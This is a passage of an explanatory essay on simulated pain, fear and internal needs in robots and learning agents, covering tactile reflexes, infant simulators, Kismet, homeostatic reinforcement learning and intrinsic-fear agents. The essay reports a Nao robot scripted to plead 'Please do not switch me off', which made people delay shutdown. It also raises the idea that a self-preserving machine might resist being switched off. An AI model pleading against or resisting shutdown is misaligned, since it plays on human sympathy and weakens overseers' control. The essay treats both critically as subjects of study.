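A single pressure threshold also can't distinguish a needle from a thumb. *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć*, a Polish report (Łysoń, 2026), describes NI-skin, a newer skin from China that is meant to get round this. Its "pain" response depends on how strong the pressure is, how small an area it falls on and how quickly its distribution changes. The skin has more than 10,000 measuring points, up to 1,110 per square centimetre, and reads them 100 times a second.

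With this skin, a robot hand loosened its grip on a spiny chestnut and drew back from a needle before the point pierced the covering. It could also hold a pencil lead half a millimetre thick, so the reflex did not prevent delicate work. When the researchers switched the reflex off, the hand kept moving and the needle destroyed some of the sensors. This comparison is good evidence that the reflex protects the hand, but weaker evidence that it would be useful in daily work. Łysoń points out that an oversensitive skin might make a robot stop every time it touched something rough.

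### Which reflex looks natural?

A reflex can also vary in strength. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered an industrial robot arm with ten air-filled pads that detect changes in pressure. They based the arm's responses on an earlier experiment in which people received stimuli at one to four times their own pain threshold. The people did not move measurably at the two lower levels. They withdrew clearly at four times the threshold, and their movement at three times was about 35% as large.

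The researchers turned this into a "pain gain" G, which runs from 0 for no withdrawal to 1 for full withdrawal. If p is the change in pressure in hectopascals, then:

- G = 0 when p is below 6
- G = 0.35 × S((p − 6) / 6) when p is from 6 to 12
- G = 0.35 + 0.65 × S((p − 12) / 8) when p is from 12 to 20
- G = 1 when p is 20 or more

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at its midpoint. A touch of 5 hectopascals does nothing, one of 9 gives a gain of 0.175, and one of 16 gives 0.675. The researchers set the pressure thresholds by trial and error on this arm and skin, so the figures would not suit another robot.

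They then compared three withdrawal reflexes. The uniform reflex moves four joints by the same amounts wherever someone touches the arm. The location-dependent reflex imitates human withdrawal by multiplying each joint's maximum movement by the gain and by a weight for the part touched. For a touch of 9 hectopascals on the upper arm, the shoulder moves about 10 degrees and the elbow about 15. The third reflex ignores human anatomy and moves the touched pad directly away from the contact.

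Fifteen people touched the arm and rated its reflexes. They found the uniform reflex the safest, most natural and most human-like, although it is the least like a human reflex, which depends on where the stimulus is, how strong it is and the limb's posture. They considered the direct withdrawal the most appropriate reaction to touch, and the imitation of human withdrawal did not rank first on any measure. The sample was small, and the researchers suggest that people may expect different movements from a machine than from a human arm. But the result fits Braitenberg's warning, because how lifelike a reflex looks can be a poor guide to how closely it resembles the living one.

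### The robot that crouches

In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged robot for warehouses and factories. Unlike earlier Digits, which had to work behind barriers, it is meant to work near people. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot "cowers in apparent fear" when a person comes round a corner in the company's promotional video.

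An onboard computer uses the robot's cameras and other sensors to scan continuously for people. Depending on the kind of human presence it detects, the robot moves out of the way, stops or lowers itself into a seated position. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

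Recognising a person from any angle, in any clothes, is more complicated than checking a pressure threshold. It almost certainly requires software trained on examples, since nobody could write a rule for every appearance. But designers still decided that a person should be the trigger and which responses should follow, so the link between trigger and response is scripted even if the recognition is learned.

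The crouch makes most sense as protection for the person. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interviewee from a robot company explains that a humanoid must recognise that it is approaching a human and not a stone pillar, and then power down parts of itself so that it can't hurt anyone. A wheeled robot can just stop, but a two-legged one that lost power while standing could fall on someone, which is probably why sitting down is one of the options. Unlike a mouse fleeing a hawk, Digit sits because it is a danger to the person, so an observer who reads the posture as fear is mistaken about which of them is in danger.

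So far the evidence that Digit 5 is safe comes mainly from its maker. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but most of those hours must come from earlier models working behind barriers. Claims Journal notes that legged robots are less predictable than wheeled ones and pose a greater risk to people nearby.

### Dolls that cry for care

Withdrawing from a needle protects a robot whether or not anyone sees it, but a cry is useful only if it changes what a listener does. Gao's team connected their artificial skin to a robot arm and a robotic face. The arm recoiled from excessive pressure. The face changed its expression as the force changed, but this did not make the arm any safer.

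Infant simulators are dolls whose behaviour consists almost entirely of this second kind of response. Schools use them to show teenagers what caring for a baby involves. A program makes the doll cry at various times of day and night, and the carer has to find out whether it needs feeding, burping, rocking or a clean nappy. The crying stops when the doll's sensors detect the right care. The doll also records how long it cried and whether anyone handled it roughly.

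The doll has slightly more internal state than Braitenberg's vehicle, because its program records that a feed is due until the bottle arrives. But the doll takes in no milk, and nothing in it runs down if nobody comes. Its "hunger" also follows a timetable, whereas a real baby's cry tends to grow stronger as her distress grows.

In *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, published in the Lancet in 2016, Sally Brinkman and colleagues tested whether a programme built around these dolls prevented teenage pregnancy. They randomly assigned 57 schools in Western Australia either to run the programme or to teach the usual curriculum. The girls were 13 to 15, and those in the programme attended classes and looked after a doll for a weekend. The researchers used hospital and abortion clinic records to follow both groups until the girls were 20.

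The programme did not reduce pregnancy. Of the 1,267 girls in the programme, 8% gave birth at least once, compared with 4% of the 1,567 girls in the other schools. The figures for abortion were 9% and 6%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the girls in the programme were still about a third more likely to have become pregnant.

The trial measured pregnancies, not how the girls responded to the crying. It also tested the whole programme, so it can't show what the doll contributed. Many girls may well have got out of bed to feed it. But if the crying did wear them out as intended, one tiring weekend did not have the deterrent effect the schools hoped for. The girls had the doll only for a weekend, so it couldn't show them what raising a child for eighteen years would be like.

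### "Please do not switch me off"

Aike Horstmann and colleagues measured a more immediate reaction in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). Participants did two tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed they were helping to improve how it interacted with people. The robot chatted in a friendly way with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. The experimenter then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

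About half the participants heard the robot object to being switched off. It said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was afraid of not waking up again. The researchers had scripted these words. The robot did not compute any danger, and nothing in it would have suffered from losing power.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on. The other 30 switched it off, but on average they took about twice as long as people who heard no objection. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. Others were surprised, or worried about doing something wrong.

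These answers suggest that people may hesitate because they pity the robot, suspect a trick or don't want to spoil an experiment. The longest delays came from people whose robot had been businesslike until it objected, and the researchers thought the sudden emotion had clashed with the participants' earlier impression of it. Surprise could explain part of the delay even if people didn't believe the robot was afraid, but it is less plausible that surprise alone explains why 13 people never pressed the button.

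The robot also had the advantage of being unfamiliar. Each participant heard it object only once and had no practical reason to switch it off. The experiment therefore can't show whether anyone would still hesitate if the robot objected every evening.

### Machines with assigned phobias

In *Spook the Machine*, Brinkmann, Yakura and colleagues (2026) studied an online game in which people tried to frighten software characters. Over 18 days around Halloween 2024, 832 participants produced 15,719 images for 89 "machines" and submitted about half of them for scoring. Each machine began with one of four phobias: losing its data, losing its network connection, being watched or becoming emotionally attached to humans.

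GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, first described the player's image in words. The phobia was a line of text in a second instruction, which told the model that it was a machine with that phobia and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the described situation triggered it. The program adjusted this rating by comparing the image with similar ones that other people had submitted to the same machine, then checked the result against a threshold.

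The threshold was fixed for a machine's first 12 images. Some machines scored only how frightening an image was and needed 60 points to give a scared reply. Others added points for unfamiliarity and needed a total of 85. In these machines, an image with 70 points for fright and 20 for unfamiliarity produced a scared reply. With only 10 points for unfamiliarity, the total fell short, and the machine replied that the image was disturbing but that it had seen such things before. This reply resembles habituation, in which an animal reacts less to a harmless stimulus as it is repeated, but the designers had scripted it as a separate outcome.

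After the first 12 images, the program adjusted the threshold so that about 30% of recent scores exceeded it. If everyone had begun submitting duller pictures, the threshold would have dropped and the machines would have kept producing scared replies at about the same rate. This keeps a game interesting, but it would be a serious fault in a real alarm, because the rate of alarms wouldn't show whether the world had become safer or more dangerous.

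The strength of the fear was scripted too. Each time a player succeeded, the next instruction to an emotional machine described a higher level of anxiety, until the last one said that it was scared to death and begging the human for mercy. The neutral machines ran on the same model but were instructed to be cold and logical. At the highest level, they analysed the danger and shut down non-essential systems.

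Emotional replies had a small effect on players. After failing to frighten a machine, players waited a median of 70 seconds before trying again if its replies were emotional and 64 seconds if its replies were neutral. With emotional replies, they also moved more quickly towards the kinds of images that had worked for others. The replies did not change how many images players submitted, or how frightening or original those images were.

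Brinkmann and colleagues interpret the longer pause cautiously. Emotional replies were about five words longer, so players may have spent some of the extra time reading. The researchers also did not check whether players found these replies more emotional, and a machine switched from one style to the other once a player had frightened it five times. The experiment shows that scripted distress was associated with slightly different behaviour in volunteers who had come to play a Halloween game, but it does not measure sympathy.

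### Why a cry can work with no need behind it

A listener responds to the sound of a cry because she can't perceive the need behind it directly, so a recording can set off the same response as a baby. Newborns, for example, cry when they hear a recording of another baby crying. Among adults, learning and social habit strengthen the effect. Brinkmann and colleagues cite decades of research in which people apply social rules to machines. They also point to robot vacuum cleaners that owners have named and bomb-disposal robots for which soldiers have held informal memorials, although neither kind of robot did anything to elicit sympathy.

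Responding to a false cry is also usually a minor mistake, since a parent loses only some sleep, while ignoring a real emergency may mean losing a child. A listener who reasons this way will answer some cries that don't reflect a real need, and a designer can exploit this.

The effect of a scripted cry depends on a listener who is willing to help. In an empty warehouse, an electronic skin can still make a robot arm pull away from a blade, but a recorded scream achieves nothing. A listener may also want to hear the distress. In *Spook the Machine*, players worked to produce a plea for mercy, which was the prize.

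Repetition is also likely to weaken a scripted cry. People keep believing a baby's cries because milk or warmth often settles her and because neglect visibly harms her. A doll can fall silent when it detects a bottle, but going unfed does it no harm. If a robot pleads at every shutdown, its owner can't tell from the plea whether a particular shutdown will do any harm. Once she notices this, she has good reason to ignore the pleas, and she may then also ignore one that coincides with a real fault.

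A machine's cry is worth listening to for long only if it depends on an internal state that varies and that help can change. Kismet, a robot head, displays distress based on such a state.

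## Machines with internal needs

The robot Kismet has a camera in each eye and can move its eyebrows, ears, eyelids and mouth. Its designers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted people to treat it rather like a baby, so that it could eventually learn from them as babies do. In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati describe three numbers in its program, which they call drives, that rise and fall with what happens to the robot. One depends on contact with people, one on the movement of other things, and one on how long the robot has been awake.

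When nobody approaches the robot, its social drive climbs towards 2000, the end of the scale that the designers labelled "lonely". A person who moves too much or leans in too close pushes the drive towards −2000. The robot's need counts as met when the drive is within a range in the middle. Biologists call keeping an internal quantity within such a range homeostasis, and the human body does it with temperature, water and stored energy.

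### Too little and too much

At the start of one test, Kismet had gone without stimulation for a while, so its stimulation drive was high and its face looked sad. An experimenter then waved a hand gently, and the drive fell into the acceptable range and the expression changed to interest. When the experimenter switched to large, sweeping waves, the drive kept falling and the face showed increasing fear, reaching a level of about 1500 out of 2000. The experimenter stopped until the fear lessened, then resumed gentle waves, and the look of interest returned. When the waving ended for good, the robot looked sad again.

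Kismet's expression also shows what kind of stimulation is wrong. Too much movement from a toy produces fear, while a face that sways too fast produces disgust, later mixed with anger. But a toy with a face can easily trigger Kismet's face detector. When the experimenter held up a toy cow, the social drive recovered as it would have for a person, then returned to the lonely end of its range when the cow's back was towards the robot. The pattern of a face acts like a sign stimulus, producing the response even when the face isn't a person's.

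A machine with an internal quantity can respond differently to the same event at different times, whereas Braitenberg's vehicle always responds to a given light in the same way. Kismet's designers made play produce happiness when the robot's drives are in range and anger when its fatigue is high, because play keeps it awake. Kismet's distress is also more informative than the crying of an infant simulator, which follows a timetable. A person can tell from Kismet's face whether to do more, do less or leave it alone, and her response changes the internal quantity that produced the expression.

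The tests are weaker evidence of how a stranger would respond, since an experimenter supplied the care. Kismet also hadn't learned to express its needs, because Breazeal and Scassellati had built the links between its drives and expressions into this version. They hoped it would one day learn to use its expressions to get what it needed, much as an older baby learns to cry on purpose. Neglect does Kismet no harm, because if a drive reaches the end of its scale, the robot goes into an emergency sleep that returns every drive to the acceptable range. Very distressed babies sometimes fall asleep too, but sleep doesn't relieve their hunger.

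### Hunger and fear in a six-legged robot

In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes a simpler use of internal quantities. He and his colleagues gave variables for hunger, fear and sex drive to a six-legged robot modelled on the praying mantis. The robot recognised objects by colour, treating green ones as predators, purple ones as mates, tall orange ones as hiding places and other orange ones as prey.

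Hunger began at zero and rose steadily with time, twice as fast as sex drive. When the robot reached a prey object, the program treated it as eaten and reset hunger to zero. In one run, the robot stood still while a predator was in view. Once the predator had gone, the robot walked to the prey, then ignored it and headed for a mate. A robot that responded only to what it saw would have kept responding to the prey, an orange object that was still there.

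The fear variable did much less. It stayed at zero until a predator came into view, jumped to a high value, and dropped back to zero as soon as the predator was out of sight. It added no information beyond what the camera detected, and a rule that stopped the robot whenever it saw green would have had much the same effect. A fear that outlasted the sight of the predator would have been more useful, because it could have kept the robot cautious while the predator was behind a rock.

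Even the hunger wasn't quite a need, because it measured time rather than energy. A robot that had walked all day was no hungrier than one that had stood still, and touching orange objects did not charge its battery. Arkin contrasts this design with a robot turtle that Grey Walter described in 1953, which avoided light unless it needed to recharge. The turtle had no separate variable for hunger, but its behaviour depended on its battery charge, which could run out.

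### Reward as the relief of a need

The designers of Kismet and the mantis robot decided which behaviour would satisfy each drive. Homeostatic reinforcement learning leaves the agent to find this out. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the drive D as the distance between an agent's internal state and its set point, the state that is best for it:

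D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ might be the agent's current energy and h₁* its set point for energy, h₂ and h₂* the same for water, and so on. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the agent moves away from its set point. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

reward = D before − D after

If energy is the only need and n and m are both 1, D is the gap between the current energy and the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal supplies 3 units.

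| Energy before the meal | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

An agent with 6 units of energy earns a reward of 3 by eating a meal, while a full agent loses 3 by eating the same meal. This definition of reward leads the agent to stop eating when full, provided that it can sense its energy and has eaten at different energy levels often enough to learn the difference. If every meal earned a fixed reward, the designer would need a separate rule to stop the agent eating.

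In this simple version, the meal is worth 3 to an agent with 6 units of energy and also 3 to an agent with only 2, although a starving animal ought to value it more. Keramati and Gutkin correct this by making n larger than m and both larger than 1. If n is 4, m is 2 and energy is still the only need, D is the square of the gap. The meal is then worth 39 to an agent with 2 units of energy, 15 to one with 6 and −9 to one with 10.

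The same change makes the agent cautious. At an energy of 4, a guaranteed meal of 3 units gives a reward of 27, while a gamble with equal chances of 6 units and nothing gives 18 on average. The change also makes one need reduce the reward for meeting another. A drink that reduces a water shortage from 4 to 1 gives a reward of 15 if the agent has no energy shortage, but about 3.4 if it is also 6 units short of energy. Animals behave in similar ways. Rats work harder for food when they have gone without it, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. But Keramati and Gutkin chose a range of n and m that produces these patterns, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

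### Making oneself hungry, and planning ahead

With the simple version of D, an agent that earns reward by relieving a need gains nothing by creating one first. Suppose its energy is 6. If it lets itself run down to 1 and then eats 9 units, it loses 5 in reward and then earns 9, for a total of 4. It would earn the same total by eating 4 units right away.

Keramati and Gutkin showed that this problem disappears if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If a delay of one step reduces a reward by a tenth, the detour earns −5 + 0.9 × 9, or 3.1, while eating at once still earns 4. They proved that with any such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the total deviation from the set point, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

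An agent trained like this can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which researchers gave animals daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, with a signal before each one. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agents learned the same response because it kept their temperature closer to the set point, whereas a threshold rule would have responded only after the temperature fell.

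But real animals don't respond only to the relief of a need. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs, though both should have relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin therefore proposed that the reward depends on how much an animal expects the food or drink to help, judging by its taste and smell. This explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. It also means that reward is only as reliable a guide to health as the estimate behind it, so an agent with a poor estimate can overeat.

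Keramati and Gutkin also asked how an agent could learn to avoid fatal states without entering them. Their simulated agents began 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time. Each step away from it brought a small punishment, so agents tended to turn back early. Among 100,000 agents, the largest deviation in 1,500 trials was 61 units. This is encouraging for needs such as hunger and cold, which usually grow gradually. But if a deviation of 50 units had been fatal, at least one agent would have died, and the method can't help at a cliff edge, where a single step can be fatal.

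### Trained agents

Most agents trained in this way exist only in simulation. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of turning a drive into a reward and found that rewarding a fall in the drive worked best. The agents had to control their own movements at a low level, and they developed adaptive behaviour from training on the internal need alone.

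*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that simulated agents have since learned to move their whole bodies to reach the food they need. Some of these agents take camera images as input and control their movements continuously instead of choosing from a short list of actions. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning* (Laurencon and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous time, which suits a body that uses energy even at rest. In a design by Dulberg and colleagues, each need has its own learner, and the learners compete to choose the next action. This seems to make learning more efficient in complex environments.

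The 2025 review also cites a physical robot as evidence that the method works outside simulation, but gives no figures for its performance. These agents show that a need can replace a long list of rewards for particular actions. It is less clear whether this works better than a carefully written ordinary reward function. The designer still has to decide which quantities count as needs and what their set points are.

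### A machine with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio asked whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. An animal has its own goals because it dies if its internal state drifts too far. In animals with minds, feelings reflect the state of the body and guide behaviour. Man and Damasio suggested that a machine that had to keep itself in a survivable state might acquire something like feelings.

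Man and Damasio would build a machine with internal needs partly from soft materials containing electronic sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a cut in the machine's skin could threaten the parts underneath, and that the machine could detect the cut and start repairing it. Software that learns from examples would connect events outside the machine with changes inside it. Man and Damasio expect that a robot concerned with its own survival might find creative solutions to problems its designers didn't foresee.

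The first step, that a machine in an unpredictable world should look after itself, is sensible, because a delivery robot with a flat battery can't make deliveries. But this robot preserves itself to make deliveries, which is still its owner's goal, and a simple rule about recharging might be enough.

The appeal to soft materials is less convincing. A skin full of sensors gives earlier and more detailed warning of damage, but a steel robot can also rust, overheat or fall downstairs, and a candle is soft and easily damaged yet has nothing at stake. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) offers a better definition of vulnerability. A body is vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. A starving animal, for example, becomes too weak to hunt. Kismet isn't vulnerable in this sense, because extreme loneliness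 doesn't damage its ability to recover.

Man and Damasio also hope that a vulnerable machine would discover its basic goals instead of getting them from a designer. Homeostatic agents only partly do this. An agent can discover that berries are good for it, but not that energy is, because a designer has already written the energy set point. In animals, natural selection produced the set points.

### Does vulnerability improve behaviour?

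Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of the proposal on a small neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many connected numbers. The network had to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits it saw also changed its learning rate, which determines how much it adjusts after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, the network could accept or reject the effect of the digit it had just seen. To decide, it tested a copy of itself on recent images at both learning rates and kept the rate that gave more accurate results.

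The researchers then repeatedly swapped the names of two digits, so that a picture of a 0 might count as a 9. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, while the vulnerable network continued to improve. The vulnerable network also performed best on average when periods of frequent swaps alternated with more stable ones, although it tended to keep its learning rate high after the frequent swaps ended.

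Vulnerability may not explain this result. A well-chosen learning rate helps a network in a changing world, however the rate is chosen. Man and colleagues compared their network only with ones whose rate was fixed or drifted randomly, and they acknowledge that they did not compare it with standard methods of adjusting the rate. A network that tried higher and lower rates directly, without waiting for a suitable digit, might have done at least as well. In their published pseudocode, a digit's effect also depends on how the network classifies it. A network that misreads a 2 as a 7 gets the effect of a 7, so the mistake can't poison it the way a misidentified mushroom could poison a person.

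A fairer test would be to give two robots the same sensors and learning program, make only one of them depend on its own condition, and then change their surroundings. If the dependent robot adapted better, that would support the claim about behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether the robot felt anything.

### From need to feeling

Regulation can happen without feeling, even in a creature that has feelings. A person's body adjusts her blood pressure all day without her noticing. Bacteria also regulate their internal chemistry, and few people think they feel hungry. Man and Damasio restrict their claim about feelings to organisms "capable of mental states", but anyone trying to build a machine that feels would need to know what makes an organism capable of them.

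Some evidence indicates that the state of the body matters to human feelings. The three women with damaged amygdalas who panicked when they inhaled carbon dioxide were responding to a disturbance inside their bodies. Their panic suggests that a bodily threat can be a powerful source of fear in people. But the women were already capable of feeling, so their panic can't show that a similar threat would produce fear in a robot.

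If a machine came to care about its own survival, it might also resist being switched off. Man and Damasio propose linking its feelings to the feelings of others, so that it would have empathy. The link would have to make the machine care about other people's distress as well as recognize it, since a swindler may know exactly how his victim feels and still cheat him.

### Disgust without a stomach

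Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, objects that survival explains only part of emotion. Many human emotions concern courtship, children and social status, and natural selection sometimes favours reproduction at the expense of the body. Female salmon, for example, exhaust themselves to death to breed. A robot that kept its battery charged and its skin intact would therefore lack much of what shaped human emotions.

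Moss's best example is Kismet's disgust. In humans, disgust evolved to keep toxins out of the body and can involve nausea and gagging. Kismet has no stomach, so Moss considers its disgust an emotion in name only. A robot designed to clear up animal waste would even have to be attracted to it.

According to Moss, the roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks argued that a robot's emotions are not fake, because they serve a practical purpose for the robot that mirrors the purpose of natural emotions. Kismet's disgust, for instance, signals that the robot is rejecting an unwanted stimulus. Breazeal and Brooks did not claim that a robot's emotions were indistinguishable from those of animals.

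This is a good defence of the design but a poor defence of the word "disgust". Kismet shows the expression when a face moves too much, and "overstimulated" would describe it more accurately, as it would a baby who turns away from an overexcited adult. The neuroscientist Michael Arbib, whom Moss quotes, suggested speaking of "motivational systems" instead of robot emotions, which would describe Kismet without implying that it feels as people do.

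Brooks also argued, more boldly, that because humans are machines, there is no reason in principle why a machine of silicon and steel could not have genuine emotions and consciousness. Moss agrees that humans are physical and chemical machines but replies that robots will not court, mate or raise children. That is a good reason to doubt that robots will have human emotions such as romantic jealousy, but a much weaker reason to deny that a robot could have some simpler feeling of its own, perhaps something unpleasant as its battery failed. Brooks's argument also has a gap. If humans are machines, some machines can feel, but it doesn't follow that a robot feels merely because it behaves as if it does.

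Having something at stake may help explain why feelings evolved, since an animal that suffers when its body is in danger has a strong reason to act. It also makes a machine whose condition can worsen a more plausible candidate for feeling than a Nao robot reciting a scripted plea. The machine remains only a candidate, because there is no agreed test for feeling in machines. An owner can still check whether her robot's distress signals accurately reflect a failing battery or torn skin, and act on them, without knowing whether the robot feels bad.

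## Machines that learn what to fear

An agent that learns by trial and error usually finds out that something is dangerous by running into it. In a simulation this does little harm, because the program can start again. A real robot's first fall may destroy it or hurt someone. Robertson (2021) writes in *Artificial Emotions for Rapid Online Explorative Learning* that a robot will eventually learn not to let a grandmother fall down the stairs, but that people could die before it does.

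Some designers have built agents that compute a fear signal, an estimate of danger that lowers the agent's reward or changes its control settings. To be useful, the signal has to rise before the harm occurs, just as a trained rat freezes at the tone that comes before a shock.

### Forgetting the edge of the hill

Even an agent that survives its mistakes may forget them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. On each turn it moves left or right by about a hundredth of the hill's width and receives a reward equal to its height, from 0 to 1. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the game ends. A good player climbs almost to the top and stays there.

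The researchers gave this game to a deep Q-network, a program that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It quickly learned to avoid falling. But as training continued, it got worse, until it moved right wherever it was. The program learns from a store of recent experiences. Once it stops falling, the old falls drop out of the store, leaving only experiences in which higher seems better. A bigger punishment for falling doesn't solve the problem, because it drops out of the store too.

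Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it in a permanent store of dangerous states, and the earlier ones in a store of safe states. It trains the fear network on equal numbers from each. The ordinary learning target for an action is the reward it brings plus the best value the agent expects from the next state. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from this:

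target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ available there. F(s′) is the fear network's output, from 0 to 1, and the fear factor λ sets its weight. If the step ends in catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. Suppose the agent steps right near the top of the hill, gets a reward of 0.9 and expects a further 10 from its new position. Its current estimate for the step is also 10. Without fear, the target is 10.9. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the estimate rises to 10.09 and the agent becomes more likely to climb. If the fear network estimates a 0.1 chance of a fall, the penalty is 40 × 0.1 = 4, which lowers the target to 6.9. The estimate then drops to 9.69, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat the step even though it did no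 harm.

All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary agent did not help in the researchers' tests, so a warning before the event seems to matter as well as the memory of it. The warning also has to come early enough. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a short fear radius kept failing because the fear network responded only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole up. The researchers then used a radius of 20 moves.

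They also tested the agents on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand games, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In *Asteroids*, the agent with fear scored higher and died less often. In *Seaquest*, it scored higher but died about as often, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to trade lives for points. An agent penalized for danger will still accept it if the reward is large enough.

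### How much can fear cost?

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose through fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, the average loss per step is at most λ × ε. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, the limit is 0.04. But if the best policy spends 5% of its time in danger, the limit is 2, which exceeds the maximum reward and so guarantees nothing. A robot barber, one of the researchers' examples, might have this problem, because a close shave requires it to work right next to the point where it would cut someone.

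The designer still has to define what counts as a catastrophe and choose the fear radius and λ. The agent also has to run into some catastrophes, since the fear network has no examples to learn from until the first one happens.

Sampling equally from the two stores can make fear excessive. Suppose the program has stored 100 dangerous states and 100,000 safe ones, and one state appears once among the dangerous states and 99 times among the safe ones. Its true risk is 1 in 100. But half of the training examples come from the much smaller dangerous store, so in training this state is labeled "dangerous" about ten times as often as "safe". A fear network that fitted these examples perfectly would give it a score of about 0.91.

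If a fence then made the place completely safe, the old accident would remain in the store. The score would still be about 0.48 after another thousand safe visits, which an agent that avoided the place would never make.

### Thirty-eight warnings

Laboratory-raised monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching their parents react to them, without being bitten. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give a software agent a similar advantage. The agent had to reach a goal along a simulated pavement, using only images from its own position. Stepping into the street ended the attempt without punishment, so an ordinary learning program got no sign that the street was worse than anywhere else.

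The researchers made 38 short examples of danger, in which the agent approached the street within three moves, and 38 examples of three moves in safe directions. They trained a network with a memory to tell the two kinds apart. While the agent learned its task, this network compared the agent's latest few views with what it had stored and estimated how closely they matched the dangerous behaviour. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the agent received a penalty. Another version used single images instead of sequences. Each attempt lasted at most 150 steps, and the results are averages over five runs of 1,000 attempts.

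| Agent | Steps before the attempt ended | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear based on single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear based on behaviour, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear based on behaviour, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear based on behaviour, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

The agents almost never reached the goal, so a longer attempt mostly means the agent stayed out of the street for longer. Fear seems to have helped a little with staying out of the street at the two lower thresholds, but at the highest threshold the agent lasted no longer than one without fear. None of the agents learned the task reliably, though methods that begin with a known good policy have earned a reward of about 0.77 in the same environment. Sanchez and colleagues partly blame the failure on their learning program, which explores poorly.

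The agent that judged single images did worst because it received a fear penalty of roughly half a point at every step, wherever it was. At that rate, an agent that survived for 100 steps would lose about 50 points, while one that walked into the street after 10 steps would lose only about 5. Constant fear can therefore make the dangerous act the most rewarding option.

Sanchez and colleagues liken the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder. According to one theory, people with this disorder store irrelevant details of a threat and so see danger in too many places. At a threshold of 0.25, even a loose resemblance to the examples brings a penalty. In one run, the agent moved away from anything that looked like danger, to a place where it received no penalty.

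The comparison is suggestive, but the results fit it only loosely. If a lower threshold made the agent more cautious, the agent with a threshold of 0.25 should have lasted longest, but the one with a threshold of 0.60 did. That gap of about 7 steps is smaller than the reported spread in the results, so it may be due to chance. The drop of more than 20 steps at a threshold of 0.95 is larger than the spread and fits the comparison better. But reacting to too many things isn't enough to show an anxiety disorder, since an oversensitive smoke alarm does the same.

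The designers supplied the examples, the size of the penalty and the threshold. To collect examples for a real robot, someone would have to bring it, or another machine, close to the danger. The fear network's training ends before the agent starts its task, so no later step relabels a feared scene as safe. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using such methods in critical infrastructure, because a badly chosen threshold could lead to unexpected risk-taking.

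### Reflexes for a robot that is still learning

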